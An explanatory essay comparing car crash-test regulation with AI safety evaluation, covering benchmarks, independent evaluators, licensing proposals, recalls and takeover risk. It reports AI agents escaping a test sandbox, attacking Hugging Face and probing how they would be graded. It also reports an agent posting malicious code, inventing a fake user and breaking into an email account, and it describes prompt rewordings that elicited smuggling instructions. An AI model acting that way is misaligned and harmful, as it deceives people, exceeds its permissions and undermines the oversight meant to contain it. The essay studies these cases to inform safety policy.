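Researchers can find such mistakes by checking test results against what happens on the road. For example, IIHS (2025) compared how people fared in cars it rated good and cars it rated poor.

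| IIHS test | Advantage of a good rating over a poor one |
|---|---|
| Front, moderate overlap | Driver 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle |
| Side | Driver 70% less likely to die in a crash on the left side |
| Roof strength | Driver 34% less likely to die or suffer serious injury in a rollover |
| Head restraints | 35% fewer neck injuries that need at least three months of treatment |
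| Front, small overlap, driver's side | Driver 12% less likely to die in any frontal crash |

Most of these figures are higher than those behind the institute's count of lives saved, which compared cars rated good with all others. The last figure is low partly because it covers all frontal crashes, only some of which resemble the test. Some newer tests don't have such evidence yet. Automatic brakes that detect pedestrians reduce crashes, but IIHS has not established that cars with good ratings for them do better than cars with poor ratings.

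### The missing theory

AI developers mostly test their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that lawmakers mistakenly expect benchmarks to work like crash tests. They reason that we expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed because we know what causes the damage, whereas nobody knows in the same way which features of a request determine a model's answer. A model learns billions of statistical associations from its training data, some of them accidental. It can therefore score well on a benchmark by picking up on a quirk of the questions, in which case the score does not guarantee that it will answer other questions well.

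To show how easily safety scores can change, researchers took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 such requests based on laws and company policies. They wrote each one in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters and the introductory sentence but not what the user wanted. They gave these to 11 models and had another AI model judge whether each of the 35,200 answers was a refusal. One model explained how to smuggle cocaine through airports when the request began with one introductory sentence but refused when it began with another. Most models' scores differed by at least 5 percentage points (about eight of the 160 requests) between their best and worst wordings, and Mixtral 8x7B's differed by 20.

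The 11 models were small ones that anyone can download, so the experiment cannot show how often a frontier model of late 2026 would fail in this way. And for the typical model, only about a quarter of the pairs of wordings compared gave significantly different results. But any such effect is a problem for the comparison with cars, because a car's crash rating does not depend on superficial details such as its paint.

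Some researchers are working on the missing theory. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures make a trait, such as deceptiveness, more common in a model during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers. If the method holds up, developers could use it to learn why a bad trait spread, but not yet to predict how a finished model will answer a particular request.

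Medicine relies less on theory than engineering does. Regulators approve drugs whose workings scientists only partly understand, because trials on a sample of patients show how often the drugs help and harm. Testers could similarly estimate how often a model gives dangerous answers by testing it on a random sample of real users' requests. The estimate would hold for similar users even if nobody could explain the failures.

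Sampling would be far less useful for predicting misuse, because a criminal rewords the same request until something works, rather than sending requests at random. If a model refuses 99.9 per cent of wordings and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63 per cent chance of success. Sampling is therefore poorly suited to the gravest dangers, though it suits the accidents that liability already handles fairly well.

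Stanovsky and colleagues would stop relying on benchmarks. For high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis and driving, they would require a human to stay involved and would audit what the system does in practice. For low-risk uses, such as summarising documents, they would require clear warnings. They think fully autonomous AI cannot be safe for high-risk uses, but Waymo's record is evidence against this. Researchers counted crashes and established that its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, without needing a theory of the software. This method works when failures are frequent enough to count and none is catastrophic.

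### Strengthening one side of the car

Car tests have misled people too, even though the physics behind them is good. By 2012 many cars earned good ratings in IIHS's moderate overlap test, in which 40 per cent of the car's width hits a barrier. But IIHS found that drivers of these cars were still dying in crashes that hit a smaller part of the front, as can happen when a car clips a tree. It added a test in which only 25 per cent of the width hits the barrier, so the force goes straight into the front wheel, the suspension and the panel in front of the driver's feet.

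Some cars that IIHS had named Top Safety Picks earned poor ratings in a new crash test, according to The Autopian's *A New Crash-Test Is Kicking Automakers' Butts*. Carmakers redesigned them, sometimes at considerable cost. But the test hit only the driver's side, and some carmakers strengthened only that side. IIHS discovered this and began testing the passenger side in 2017. Jeep later added a large bracket behind the Wrangler's front passenger-side wheel, apparently as a patch to pass the passenger-side test.

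AI developers can also improve a score without improving much else. They may train a model on problems very like those in a benchmark, or the benchmark's own questions may end up in the training data. When carmakers reinforced the driver's side, they protected drivers in every similar crash, but a model that has learned to refuse 500 particular requests may be no safer when given a new one.

NHTSA can publish every detail of its frontal crash test because a maker who designs a car for the test has to build a stronger car. If a regulator published the dangerous requests it used to test AI models, a developer could train its model to refuse those and little else. The regulator would therefore have to keep the requests secret or replace them often. A company that failed would then find it harder to check the result or challenge it in court, and Congress gave carmakers the means to do both.

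*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a numerical test that China already has for chatbots. A technical standard issued under China's rules on generative AI calls for developers to compile at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so a company cannot pass by making a model that refuses everything. Like a car standard, this has a set test and a published limit. But the developer chooses the questions, and a model that answers one dangerous request in 20 can pass and still be useful to a criminal. The test also partly measures political obedience, because Chinese rules require these services to uphold "core socialist values".

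IIHS deals with cars designed for its tests by changing the tests. After finding that people still died in severe side crashes, it introduced a side test with 82 per cent more crash energy in 2021. Its frontal tests had run for 27 years without rating back-seat protection when, in 2022, it put a dummy the size of a small woman in the back seat for the moderate overlap test, because most protection had gone to the front seats. The Autopian reports that the Toyota RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, which had scored well for years, earned only marginal and poor ratings in the new test.

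### Right once and right every time

One crash test can represent all cars of the same design because identical cars in identical crashes suffer nearly the same damage. An AI model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so a single trial is weaker evidence about an AI model than a single crash is about a car.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes occur at random. It will refuse five times in a row only 86 per cent of the time (0.97 to the power of 5). A safety test that included the request only once would most likely miss the problem. AI models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test.

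A model may also score well on a safety benchmark mainly because it is more capable. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used standard tests to give each of dozens of models a single score for general ability, and found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. One of these benchmarks, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, so a model that knows more tends to do better. A developer can therefore report rising safety scores while its models become more useful to criminals. To show that a safety measure works, the developer would have to compare models of similar ability with and without it, much as Kahane compared the same car before and after it received a new device.

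### A limit based on perplexity

If testers cannot measure how dangerous a model is, they might at least measure how powerful it is. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down together, but he left open how anyone would measure their speed, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

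In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before. Testers record the probability, p, that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln p over all the tokens is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower numbers mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens.

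OpenAI published its own loss figures for the first time, showing a fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to under 0.8 for its newest models. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave the right token rose from about 37 to about 45 per cent. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each drop in loss brought new abilities, though the overall gain looks modest. Fluent conversation came first, then expert-level skill in computer security, and most recently results on open problems in mathematics. Loss also still distinguishes between models, whereas many benchmarks have become too easy to do so.

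Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools to monitor it. They would also agree on ways to check one another's safety claims. He did not say where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

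Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and explaining why he would not base a limit on them alone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, but objects that it leaves out much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Loss is measured after pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins.

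OpenAI's models support the first objection. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have applied equally to both models. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems because it can teach a model to satisfy the scoring rule instead of the user. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that developers could spend a pause in pretraining finding better ways to train.

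A carmaker would game a crash test to make its car look better, but a developer close to the limit would game a test to make its model look worse. OpenAI measured a model's loss on the company's internal source code. A developer facing a limit based on such a test could leave similar code out of pretraining and add it later. Competitors cannot run that test without OpenAI's code, so a shared limit would need a shared set of texts that no developer had trained on.

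Perplexity is closer to a car's engine power than to its crash-test result. Andrew Ng's objection to regulating motors therefore applies to it, since a powerful model with good safeguards can be safer than a weaker one without them. Pachocki would presumably answer that the limit only determines when developers have to prove they are in control. But somebody must then judge whether the developers understand their models well enough to continue, and perplexity cannot help with that. Still, two rival companies have now published figures they used to keep secret, and carmakers in 1965 did nothing comparable with their crash data.

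### Examiners inside the companies

Even a good test is of limited use to the public if only the developer runs it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners that governments place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

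In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works on an agreed set of questions. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These examiners can see more than NHTSA usually does. The agency tests finished cars that it buys from dealers, while an examiner inside an AI company can study a model before its release and watch how the company's own staff use it. But the law requires banks to accept their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement. METR has long relied on donations instead of fees from the companies it evaluates, which reduces its incentive to please them. A developer could still end METR's access by ending the agreement,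 so METR's main protection is that doing so would embarrass the developer.

The field is also small. The Apollo Research paper on training had co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. Working together gives evaluators knowledge they could hardly get elsewhere, but makes it more awkward to publish a damning report about a colleague's model.

### A crash-test institute for AI

In *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, Kevin Frazier (2023), who has since opposed many new AI laws, proposed a more independent tester modelled on IIHS. It would develop and update tests for AI models and publish the results in a form ordinary people could understand, but it would have no power to block a model. His slogan was "information before regulation", and he expected the results to influence customers first and lawmakers later.

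Frazier attributes the influence of IIHS partly to its independence. When carmakers advertised their 1972 models as safer, for example, the institute tested them and found that they cost more to repair than the previous models after the same crashes. He suggests three ways to pay for a similar institute for AI: contributions from insurers, a trust funded by the largest developers, or money from the Federal Reserve, so that its budget would not depend on yearly votes in Congress.

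Insurers pay when cars crash, so they lose money if the crash-test institute they fund is too lenient. AI developers who fund a trust have no such reason to want strict tests, although a trust they could not withdraw from would protect the testers' budget. Funding by insurers would be the best model, but many insurers are now trying to exclude AI from their policies.

Frazier recognises that the consortium would have to compete with AI companies for staff. He also acknowledges that car crashes are immediate and visible, while some harms from AI may develop over years and go unnoticed even by experts. IIHS can buy a car and take it apart, but a customer who pays for a chatbot gets only its answers, with the developer's safeguards in place. To test what the model could do without those safeguards, the consortium would need the developer's cooperation or a law that required it.

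### Private regulators with a licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would create an entire market in such testing. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while industry lacks the democratic authority to decide which risks society should accept. Under the "regulatory markets" that Hadfield and Clark propose, each side would do what it is suited to:

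1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars.
2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve it, and the government licenses those that can show their methods work.
3. The law requires every AI company in the field to hire a licensed regulator. The company chooses which one and may switch.
4. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and can fine it.
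5. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

An AI company would like to hire the most lenient regulator, so Hadfield and Clark argue that regulators should compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because all of them must meet the government's target to keep their licences. The threat of losing a licence must be believable, so they suggest limiting how much of the market one regulator can serve. If a single firm oversaw every developer, the government would struggle to revoke its licence.

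Their example for frontier models is the danger that someone uses one to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every developer had to hire a licensed "red team", a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would license only red teams whose approval "warrants high confidence" that the model would not help with such a weapon. The panel would decide what counted as high confidence and add more specific requirements as the science improved.

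The plan fits driverless cars better than biological weapons, because a government can count crashes and see which regulator's clients have too many. Epidemics would be too rare to compare in this way. If the clients of a careless red team had a 1 per cent chance of causing one each year, and those of a careful team a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of five years without an epidemic would be 95 per cent for the first group and 99.5 per cent for the second. Their records would almost certainly look the same, so the experts would have to judge the red teams' methods instead of their results.

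Thomas (2026) makes a similar objection in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He argues that the expert panel would have to develop and run its own tests to verify the private testers' results, duplicating their work. Some duplication may be worth the money, since NHTSA also repeats tests carmakers have already done. But if the panel can run the tests well, it is less clear why the developers should choose their own testers.

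Thomas also criticises SB 813, a California bill that was pending when he wrote in April 2026. It would let a state commission license private verifiers, whose approval could give companies some protection from lawsuits. Companies could ignore the scheme, so it would not restrain the least careful ones.

### One body for the whole industry

Mark Thomas, a law student at Harvard, prefers a single industry body with compulsory membership. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American stockbroking firms under a federal agency's supervision. His proposal is similar to City Journal's but more detailed. Under his plan, Congress would create an agency to supervise AI and require every large developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, an existing association that includes all the major American developers except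 xAI. The forum would write safety rules, and the agency would have the final say on them.

Members would fund the forum through fees, as stockbrokers fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, so the forum could match industry salaries. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Minor changes, such as an updated benchmark, could take effect at once, and the agency would have time to reverse them. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the developer would have to run further tests before release. A company that released the model without them could face a fine or have the model suspended.

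Developers could not shop around for a lenient tester under this plan, because there would be only one. But its members might make the rules lenient for everyone. Agreeing on weaker rules would be easier for the forum's members, perhaps a dozen AI companies, than for stockbrokers, who have thousands of competitors to persuade. Thomas accepts that the plan concentrates power and wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also argues that a dozen companies are easier to watch than the 3,000 among which the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid.

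| Arrangement | Who pays the testers? | Who can publish? | What discourages lenient testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Varies; METR has long relied on donations | The evaluators, subject to redactions and, at OpenAI, requests for delay | Mainly their reputation |
| Frazier's consortium | Insurers, a trust funded by developers, or the Federal Reserve | The consortium | Developers do not choose the tester |
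| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | The developer, which must hire one | Depends on the terms the government sets | The tester can lose its licence |
| Thomas's industry body | All large developers, through fees | The body and its agency, which also take public comments on rules | Developers cannot switch, and the agency can overrule the body |

Anthropic has proposed that the government assign some evaluators at random. This would fit into several of these plans and remove most of a tester's reason to please the developer, as NHTSA does for car tests by choosing the laboratories itself.

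Thomas's example of a biological test depends on a score that separates models needing more tests from models that are safe to release. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge could not separate the two, and the forum's experts would start with much the same tests. They could set the threshold low and delay many harmless models, or set it high and risk approving a dangerous one. Unlike IIHS, which has a record of real crashes, they would have no record of real attacks from which to learn which mistake they were making.

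## Whether accidents can teach in time

IIHS has its record of real crashes because cars crash every day. A crash may be a disaster for the people in it, but the country survives and investigators can study the wreck. Engineers who find the same injury in hundreds of crashes know which part to redesign. A standard, a lawsuit or a crash rating may then push the carmaker to act, but all three depend on people having already been hurt.

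### What 40,000 deaths a year can reveal

Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If the deaths are independent of one another, chance alone typically moves the yearly number by about its square root, which is 200, or 0.5 per cent of the total.

| Deaths expected in a year | Typical random variation | As a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (all American road deaths) | 200 | 0.5% |
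| 7,000 (pedestrians) | 84 | 1.2% |
| 100 (one popular car, for example) | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

A measure that cut all road deaths by 2 per cent would save 800 people a year, four times the typical random variation, so chance would not hide the effect. Researchers still have to compare similar cars or similar states, because mileage, drinking and the weather also change from year to year.

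The effect of a safety feature is harder to detect in a smaller group of drivers. Kahane estimated that energy-absorbing steering columns cut the deaths he studied by 12 per cent. If 100 drivers of one model were dying in such crashes each year, the new column would save 12 of them, too few to distinguish from luck in a single year. Across ten such models, it would save 120 out of 1,000, which is unlikely to be luck.

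### Four quiet years

There are no such numbers for a catastrophe that happens once or never. No AI catastrophe has happened in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through four is (1 − p)^4. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, four quiet years rule out any value of p that would have made them less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where (1 − p)^4 = 0.05, so:

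p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 1 − 0.473 = 0.527

The four quiet years therefore rule out only a yearly chance above about 53 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, there would still be a 66 per cent chance of four quiet years. Ruling out a constant 10 per cent would take 29 quiet years, and ruling out 1 per cent would take about 300.

Even the 53 per cent limit assumes that the danger stayed the same each year, but the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022. If the yearly chance had risen from 0.1 per cent to 1, then 5, then 20 per cent, four quiet years would still have been 75 per cent likely. The fifth year could then be more dangerous than any before it.

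This record cannot rule out a risk of 20 per cent or a risk of zero, so it is not evidence that the danger is high. Estimating the risk requires other evidence, and smaller accidents are the most promising source.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of the system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The immediate damage was limited. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of agents took part, trying to find out how the test would be graded. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that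 it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full danger but had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a second reason for caution, early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. The new monitoring, which no law required, added about 20 per cent to OpenAI's computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

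The first repairs were not enough. A month later, agents escaped from a secure test system again, and OpenAI paused training for a second time, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. Models now train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company monitors every internal use of a model with access to tools, because the July incident showed that isolation alone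 could not contain highly capable models.

The second round of repairs came four months after the accident, which is quick by the car industry's standards. But some of what OpenAI learned was already common knowledge elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan write that existing control methods would have prevented the break-in, and many security specialists blamed the company for neglecting basic precautions. Carmakers in the 1950s were similarly slow to act on the physicians' advice.

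Near misses are frequent enough to measure. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. If the episodes are independent, a count of 10,000 would vary by chance by only about 1 per cent, so a developer could soon tell whether a new safeguard had reduced the number.

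To estimate the risk of a catastrophe from this, the developer would also need to know how often such an episode would end in one, and nobody knows whether that is closer to one in a million or one in 10,000. Another 10,000 episodes would carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at the first rate and a 63 per cent chance at the second.

The count also leaves out whatever agents manage to hide. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave a challenge to an agent running on Claude, and the agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When the software's maintainer resisted, the agent created a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. People discovered this deception, but if the number of known deceptions falls next year, the count won't show whether agents have become more honest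 or merely better at deceiving.

### How long a rule takes

NHTSA's standard for electric vehicles shows how long careful rule-making can take. The standard requires that batteries not leak, break loose or shock rescuers in a crash. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022), the agency in 1991 first asked the public what such a standard should cover, proposed one in 1998 and issued the rule in 2010. The 2010 rule revised a first version that NHTSA had issued in 2000, which itself took nine years.

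Frontier models change much faster. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was on the market by 12 June 2026, and Fable 5.2 came out five months later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #194*). A week after that, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed new models from OpenAI and Google. At one version every five months, a developer would release about 45 models in the 19 years between NHTSA's first notice and the 2010 rule, and more than 20 before the rule's first version.

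The GW Regulatory Studies Center explains that engineering standards require fairly mature technology whose performance laboratories can measure consistently, and that the public must have a chance to comment. Detailed rules can also hold back improvements. Cameras that replace side mirrors went on sale in Europe in 2016 but were still unavailable in the United States in 2022, because the American standard was written for mirrors.

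A law that takes a long time to pass may also be designed for the wrong technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. Parekh, summarising reporting by the New York Times, notes that the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during this kind of testing, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident.

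This is an equally good argument against detailed mandates for AI and against waiting for a disaster before starting to write a law. If a rule takes nine years, a government that begins after an accident will finish long after the model that caused the accident is obsolete. Even a well-publicised near miss may not hurry lawmakers. After the Hugging Face break-in, US Representative Ted Lieu filed a bill to require a "kill switch", but Parekh reports that he could not attract enough interest.

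Officials can move quickly when they have existing standards to copy, but few exist for AI. Car regulators had them in 1966 and issued their first standards less than five months after the Act became law, about as long as Anthropic took to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2.

But the legal duty to recall unsafe cars does not depend on a mature test, and it applies even if nobody has been hurt yet. A similar duty for AI developers would not become outdated with each new model, and the state laws on incident reporting would give officials some of the information they need to enforce it.

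OpenAI also favours rules that can change as models improve, and wants governments to agree on some safeguards now and strengthen them with experience. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about a system's risks used in aviation and nuclear power. Each new model would need a new argument, so lawmakers would not have to keep rewriting a test. But somebody independent must be able to tell a good argument from a bad one, and OpenAI concedes that a safety case for AI is hard to make as rigorous as one for a reactor.

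### Calling a product back

When something does go wrong, a developer can sometimes repair a model much faster than a carmaker can repair a car.

| Product | Who makes the repair | Time needed once a remedy exists | What remains dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a mechanical fault | A dealer, when the owner brings it in | Weeks to years | Cars whose owners ignore the notice |
| Car with faulty software | The maker, by wireless update | Days | Cars that miss the update |
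| Model on the developer's computers | The developer | Hours | Whatever the model has already done or told people |
| Model with published weights | Each person who has a copy | No limit | Every copy that nobody replaces |

Most customers use frontier models that run on computers the developer controls, so the developer can change or withdraw a model for everyone. In this respect AI is easier to regulate than cars. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, which no carmaker could have done with cars already on the road.

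Fast withdrawal helps little until somebody notices the fault. Reuters reports that the Hugging Face attack caught OpenAI's officials unaware, and an emergency stop that works in 35 seconds cannot help before someone orders it. Withdrawal also cannot undo what a model has already done. A customer who obtained instructions for growing a virus still has them, and malicious code an agent has planted in another company's system stays there. Because sudden withdrawal harms businesses that depend on the model, a company or an official may also hesitate to order it.

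Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. This has benefits. A hospital can use the model without sending patients' records to the developer, researchers can study it closely, and no company or government can suddenly take it away.

For the same reason, nobody can recall the model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but a criminal can keep the old one and train it further to remove its safeguards. A thief who copied the weights of a hosted model could do the same.

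Testing before release therefore matters much more for a model with published weights than for an equally capable one that the developer hosts. As a compromise, a developer could first host the model itself for several months, then publish the weights if nothing serious went wrong. This trial would reveal common faults but, by the same arithmetic as for the four quiet years, very little about rare ones.

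### Christiano's warning

How much these limits matter depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control events on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

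Christiano puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Over three years he puts it near 50 per cent if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail to*). A constant chance of 21 per cent a year would produce the three-year figure. The quiet years rule out only annual chances above 53 per cent, so they are consistent with his estimate. He also expects the danger to grow quickly as AI does more of the work of improving AI. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave a 1 in 3 chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year unless development slows.

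These numbers are one expert's judgement, and other experts who know the same facts give much lower ones. But Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that Christiano long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so he has abandoned his earlier view. He has also joined the board of OpenAI's foundation while urging AI companies to stop work they regard as valuable. Someone who gives Christiano's three-year forecast only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and otherwise expects no danger, should still put the risk at about 5 per cent.

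If Christiano is right, the history of cars offers little help with the worst danger. Car safety improved because people studied crash victims and changed the next model, but after an AI takeover they might be unable to change anything. He wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the most powerful system, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw things going wrong.

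Nuclear history gives this worry some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Ord concludes that developers should not leave safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it. Hatz adds that finding out why a policy that worked elsewhere would not work for AI is itself a useful lesson. In Christiano's view, such lessons are the main use of the comparison with cars.

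### Huang's reply

Jensen Huang told Axios in July 2026 that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". He thought scaring workers and companies away from using AI was more dangerous, and he asked policymakers not to restrict AI because of scenarios that have not happened.

Exaggerated fear does harm, but four years without a disaster is weak evidence that one won't happen, because AI changes every few months and can cause new kinds of disaster. Huang needs another reason to believe that people will stay in control of much more capable models.

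If he is nevertheless right, AI accidents will resemble car crashes, numerous and limited, and companies, courts and existing regulators can learn from them. Cars would then be an excellent guide to AI, though an uncomfortable one for people who want to leave safety to the market, given how carmakers behaved before 1966.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a middle position. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that such technologies transform society gradually, because inventors must turn discoveries into useful products and organisations must then learn to work differently, so people have time to adapt. In July 2026, Narayanan added in *What will be left for us to work on?* that this holds unless something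 breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Christiano expects such a break, and much of their disagreement is about whether it will happen soon.

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in September, after the Hugging Face break-in. They had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. The first error matters most for the comparison with cars, because slow adoption protects the public only from harm that occurs where a product has been adopted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

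But they think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, that trouble will become visible while the harm is still small. The agents caused little damage and hid their tracks badly, and the public reacted fiercely. This is encouraging, but the evidence is one-sided, because the agents people catch are bound to be the ones that hid badly.

Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They also want more research on controlling agents, tools that put the results into practice, and standards for how the companies are run. They think spending on control, such as containing and monitoring agents, will probably achieve more than spending on giving agents the right goals.

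If they are right, the most useful parts of car law are recalls, defect investigations and liability, which turn small accidents into improvements. But American car law applies mainly to vehicles offered for sale. An AI law modelled on it would also have to cover activity inside the developer's own laboratory, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face started out.
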